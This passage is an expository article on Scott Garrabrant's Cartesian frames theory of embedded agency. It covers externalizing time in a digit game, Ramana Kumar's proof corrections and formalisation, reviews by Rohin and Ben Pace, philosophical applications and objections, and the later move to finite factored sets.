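|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then reverse Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
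| **1, then reverse Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef sees Zoe's digit, the second, before choosing the third, but it is not observable in this frame. When Zoe copies or reverses Yosef's first digit, the second digit depends on his choice, so the environment alone doesn't determine it. He also can't make his first digit depend on a move that Zoe hasn't made yet.

Let T be the partition by first digit. Externalizing T splits the rows into two groups of four, and Yosef picks one row from each group, which gives him 4 × 4 = 16 options. The environment picks the first digit and one of Zoe's four policies, which gives eight columns. Once the first digit is fixed, copying or reversing it is the same as picking 0 or 1, so the eight columns reduce to four, one for each pair of first two digits. Externalizing therefore turns the 8×4 frame into a 16×4 frame whose rows are all the ways the third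 digit can depend on the first two. The second digit is observable in this frame, so it is observable after T.

Yosef has more options after giving up a choice because he now needs a policy for the third digit for each first digit the environment might supply, just as Alice needed both a restaurant and a recipe. Before, each option fixed his first digit, so he needed a policy only for that case.

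We can continue to the end of the game, each time externalizing the history so far in the original frame:

| | Size of frame | Digits Yosef controls | Digits Yosef observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 8×4 | first, third | none |
| **After the first digit** | 16×4 | third | first, second |
| **After the second digit** | 16×4 | third | first, second |
| **After the third digit** | 1×8 | none | all three |

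Zoe's move doesn't change the frame, because Yosef has no choice to move to the environment at that point. His frame after the first digit already includes his responses to whatever she does. Each frame represents Yosef from a given moment onwards. To represent only his choice of the first digit, we would use the sister frame External^/T(C), whose agent has two options.

Garrabrant proves that this pattern is general. As T becomes finer, the agent never gains a controllable property and never loses an observable one. The result for control holds because the later agent is a member of the team that makes up the earlier one, and the team can ensure anything that a member can ensure whatever its teammates do. The result for observation holds because the later agent chooses separately in each of a larger number of cases. If the earlier agent could carry out "if P then a, else b", the later one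 can do so in each case and combine the results into a single plan. Garrabrant describes time as a kind of ritual in which an agent gives up control over the world in exchange for being able to condition on it.

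## What the operations contributed to research on embedded agency

This account of time ended the series in November 2020. Garrabrant wrote that he would probably leave Cartesian frames alone for a while and that he hoped more people would work on them. Some of the earliest follow-up came from readers who checked his proofs.

### Corrections and formalisation

Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist who works on machine-checked proofs, found a false claim about control. It concerned the *sum* of two frames, C ⊕ D, in which the agent chooses which of two games to play and makes its move there, while the environment needs a response ready for each game. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proved that, degenerate cases aside, the agent of the sum can ensure a property exactly when it could ensure it in at least one of the games. He had added that the same holds for controllable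 properties. Kumar's counterexample uses two worlds, x and y:

| | first column | second column |
|---|---|---|
| **C, first row** | y | x |
| **C, second row** | x | x |
| **D, first row** | x | y |
| **D, second row** | y | y |

C's agent can ensure x but can't prevent it, because both of its rows contain x. The same is true of D's agent and y. Neither agent controls anything, but the agent of the sum can get x from C's second row or y from D's second row, so it controls which world comes about. Garrabrant deleted the claim, whose proof he had skipped as "trivial". He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurable properties, and that controllable ones were added much later. Commitments give a simpler counterexample. An agent committed to carrying an umbrella controls nothing, and neither does one committed to leaving it at home, but an agent that can choose between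 the two commitments controls whether it carries one.

Another mistake involved agents with no options. Garrabrant had compared eight definitions of observation, including the product, tensor and round-trip versions, and argued that they are all equivalent. Kumar showed that they differ on the *null* frame, whose matrix has no rows and no columns. Under the original definition, its agent observes every property because no pair of options could fail the test. The product version gives the same result, since splitting an empty matrix and recombining it gives an empty matrix. The tensor version gives a different result because a team's environment options are pairs of functions defined on the teammates' options, and exactly one such pair exists when there are no options to map. The team's frame therefore has one column, while the null frame has none. Kumar confirmed that adding a clause under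 which an agent with no options observes everything makes the definitions equivalent again.

He also corrected Garrabrant's claim that assuming "S or T" gives the same frame, up to labels, as the product of assuming S and assuming T. The claim fails for any finite agent with more than one option, because the two frames have different numbers of rows. In the four-option umbrella frame, assuming "rain or sun" leaves four rows, while the product has sixteen, which shrink to four only when we delete duplicates. Garrabrant weakened the claim to biextensional equivalence. With Rohin's help, Kumar proved the weaker version for properties that don't overlap and are both observable. If they aren't both observable, the product can contain policies that the agent lacks, as the two-option frame showed.

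Kumar was also formalising the theory in higher-order logic (HOL), the language of a family of programs that check proofs step by step. He had trouble with the collection of all frames, which is too large for HOL to treat conveniently as a set. It has to include frames with infinitely many options and, for any two frames, their lollipop, whose agent options are the mappings from one to the other. Kumar asked whether he would lose much by keeping to finite frames. Garrabrant didn't think so, since he had mostly imagined finite cases, though a later extension to game theory might need infinite sets of mixed strategies.

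Kumar pointed out that some restriction is necessary in any logic, because a set of worlds cannot contain every frame over itself. If it could, each subset of the worlds would give the agent's options in a different frame, and so correspond to a different world. But by Cantor's theorem, a set always has more subsets than elements.

### How readers judged the theory

Rohin reviewed Cartesian frames favourably in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He wrote that people in AI safety had discussed where to draw the line around an agent for quite a while, but nobody had formalised the question well. Frames make it possible to compare different ways of drawing the line and give a precise meaning to words like "subagent". He also warned readers not to expect a method for finding the agents inside a neural network. The operations don't provide one because they start from an existing frame. Externalizing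 a choice turns one frame into another, but somebody has to supply the first frame, with its options and its worlds, and the theory has no procedure for extracting these from a network's weights.

Rohin judges foundational work partly by whether he can explain its main results without heavy notation. Cartesian frames did very well by this standard, since he skipped most of the proofs and could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. The exception was the general definition of a subagent, which he found so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary.

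Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, gave the opening post a vote of +9 in the site's review of 2020. He had read the mathematics several times before a few examples helped him understand it. He valued the post for a personal lesson, that treating more facts as fixed leaves a person with less agency. The lesson influenced how he thought about his life, but it doesn't depend on the operations.

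### What the 2021 paper offered philosophers

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that a better account of the available acts would help philosophers with several existing problems.

Cartesian frames apply to the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds. People make decisions using simplified descriptions, and the best act in the simplified problem may not be the best in a more detailed one. We can convert a frame from one level of detail to the other. To coarsen a frame, we replace each world in the matrix with its simpler description. Refining is harder, since many detailed worlds fit one simple description. For example, if all we know is that Amy has a sandwich for lunch, her socks could be red or yellow. The paper solves this by giving the environment an extra choice that fills in the missing detail.

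The same construction defines subagents. A player's choice partly specifies the team's option, just as a simple description partly specifies the detailed world, and the extra environment supplies whatever the player leaves open. The mathematics of detail and of teams is therefore largely the same, which is an attractive result. But it doesn't answer Savage's question, because it doesn't determine which act is best at either level.

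Cartesian frames could also be used to study group rationality. The independence thesis holds that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Some earlier work tested this by asking whether learning strategies that succeed for individuals alone also succeed in a group. In those models, a group is rational if its members succeed, and it has no actions of its own. A frame gives the group actions, so the group and its members could be held to the same standard, such as maximising expected utility. The approach also differs from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences, in which the individuals and the group all rank the same alternatives, because a team and its members can have quite different options.

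Besides using commitments to relate a person to a later self, the paper suggests applying frames to models of how language evolved, where they might justify treating a community of learners as one learner with many parts. It also raises questions about values, such as which members of a group most need to share the group's aims. These are all proposals for research. The paper's theorems concern frames themselves, and comparing groups with individuals would need a theory of expected utility, which frames lack.

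### Objections and replies

One reader asked where the agent's freedom could come from if prior causes settle everything it does. Rohin's point that a frame describes agency from the inside answers this, since such a frame does not describe the underlying physics.

Another reader raised a sharper version of this concern. If every pair of options led to a different world, a frame would only record the two choices. The interesting frames send different pairs to the same world, but the microscopic laws of physics don't merge distinct states in this way. The reader concluded that W must be a simplified model of the world, and wondered why anyone would put several frames on a model made to suit one agent.

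One drawback of simplified worlds is that what an agent can observe depends on their level of detail as well as on the agent. Suppose that all the cells of a matrix are different, and that some columns lie inside P and others outside it. A row for "if P then a, else b" would share cells with both a and b, which is impossible when a and b are different rows. An agent with two or more options can therefore observe nothing that wasn't already certain. The four-option umbrella agent can observe rain only because its worlds don't record which policy it followed, so its eight cells contain just four worlds. Garrabrant regards simplified worlds as normal, and one reason to keep W fixed is that it lets us compare a team with its members.

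What an agent can observe in a Cartesian frame can depend on how much detail the worlds record. In one of Garrabrant's examples, whether a number is prime is unobservable if the worlds record the temperature, and becomes observable if they don't. Garrabrant wondered whether this dependence might be the same thing as observation after a time, which he defines by externalizing. A reader worked through the example and sketched an argument that no externalizing of the frame that includes temperature gives the one that omits it. If that is right, simplifying a description and letting time pass make things observable in different ways.

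Garrabrant called connecting frames with logical uncertainty "a major open problem" and offered no solution. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows, such as whether a very large number is prime. Frames start with a set of possible worlds, most of which never happen. This causes no trouble when the uncertainty is about the weather. But an agent that hasn't calculated whether a number is prime has to allow for both answers, and there is no consistent world in which the wrong answer is true.

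The difficulty is worst when the uncertain fact is the agent's own choice. In a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor", an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and then has to choose, and its choice helps determine whether it receives the proof. Garrabrant wanted to say that the decision about how to respond comes before the proof in some logical sense, so the full proof is not a true input. He thought frames were a step towards this, since they don't take inputs as given.

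Rohin's own reservation is that observation is all or nothing. Besides the updateless notion and the weaker one that comes from externalizing first, Garrabrant suggested requiring only that the agent be able to follow some kinds of policy, such as continuous ones. This might extend the idea to game theory, where two players each choose a probabilistic strategy while knowing the other's. He also proposed listing every pair of partitions such that some part of the agent can choose the first while observing the second. Yosef, for example, can choose his first digit while observing nothing, or his third while observing the first two. Garrabrant thought the boundary of this list, where an agent can't choose more finely without observing less, looks a lot like time.

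Frames also lack probabilities and utilities. Utilities look easy to add, since the worlds in the snack example could already be levels of enjoyment. For probabilities, Garrabrant and colleagues propose a measure over the environment's options, but note that how it interacts with the rest of the theory would still have to be worked out. Externalizing shows why this takes work. If we know the chance of rain and then externalize the umbrella, the environment determines both the rain and the umbrella, but we don't know how likely the umbrella is.

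Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, showed how to treat Cartesian frames as a case of his "generalised models". These models do include probabilities, and are designed for moving between imperfect descriptions of the world.

### From frames to finite factored sets

Garrabrant next set out to replace the foundations of Cartesian frames with a new theory, finite factored sets. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP, he told Daniel Filan that he had finished the work on frames unsatisfied. He had wanted to derive notions such as time instead of assuming them, but a frame still assumes a function from A × E to W. It also assumes that A × E is a product, so the agent's option and the environment's option can vary independently. He wanted to know where that independence comes from.

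A *factorization* of a finite set S is a set of partitions of S, none of them trivial, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one element. A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with a factorization. For example, the questions "is there an umbrella?" and "is it raining?" factorize the four umbrella worlds, because each pair of answers fits exactly one world. To represent the four-option frame, we let S be the eight pairs of options, with the agent's option and the environment's option as the two factors. W then becomes one of many partitions of S, replacing the function that was built into the definition of a frame. Two pairs belong to the same part of W if they lead to the same world.

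The factors determine how partitions are ordered in time. The *history* of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. Two partitions are *orthogonal*, the theory's version of independence, if their histories share no factors, and one comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. If the factors are umbrella and rain, the question "does the umbrella match the weather?" has both in its history, so it comes after each of them. If the factors are instead umbrella and matching, rain has both in its history and comes after them.

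Cartesian frames were designed to favour neither description, whereas a factorization requires choosing one. We can sometimes infer from data which to choose. In the interview, Garrabrant considers a number that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and defines "grue" as a green 0 or a blue 1. If number and colour are independent, number and grueness usually aren't, which is evidence that colour is the more basic concept.

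The subagent relation has a counterpart here. Let C be the choices of a team member, D the output of the team, and W whatever we care about in the world. C is a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to W given D. A member of a tightly run team affects the world only through the team's official output, so once we know that output, we learn nothing more about the world from the team's internal discussions. Unlike the original relation, this one stays the same if we swap C and W. Garrabrant acknowledged that it might have lost something, since it is hard to say what it would mean for the world to be a subagent of the team.

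Garrabrant hoped to carry much of the earlier theory over to finite factored sets, and said that he could already define what it is for one partition to observe another. Defining an agent had become harder. He usually defined agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past because the agent predicts it and acts on the prediction. Finite factored sets were an attempt to describe time so that nothing has to travel backwards, which made that definition harder to support. Filan also asked how the work might reduce the risk from advanced AI. Garrabrant said he had opinions in both directions about its usefulness. But when he thought about more practical questions, such as what it would mean for a system to optimise only locally, he kept finding the same gaps, including the lack of a good account of the boundary between an agent and its environment.

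Researchers in reinforcement learning have since argued for a premise close to Garrabrant's starting premise. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel et al. (2025) examine properties that earlier work had proposed as essential to agency, and argue that whether a system has them depends on the frame of reference. They conclude that any basic science of agency has to be frame-dependent.
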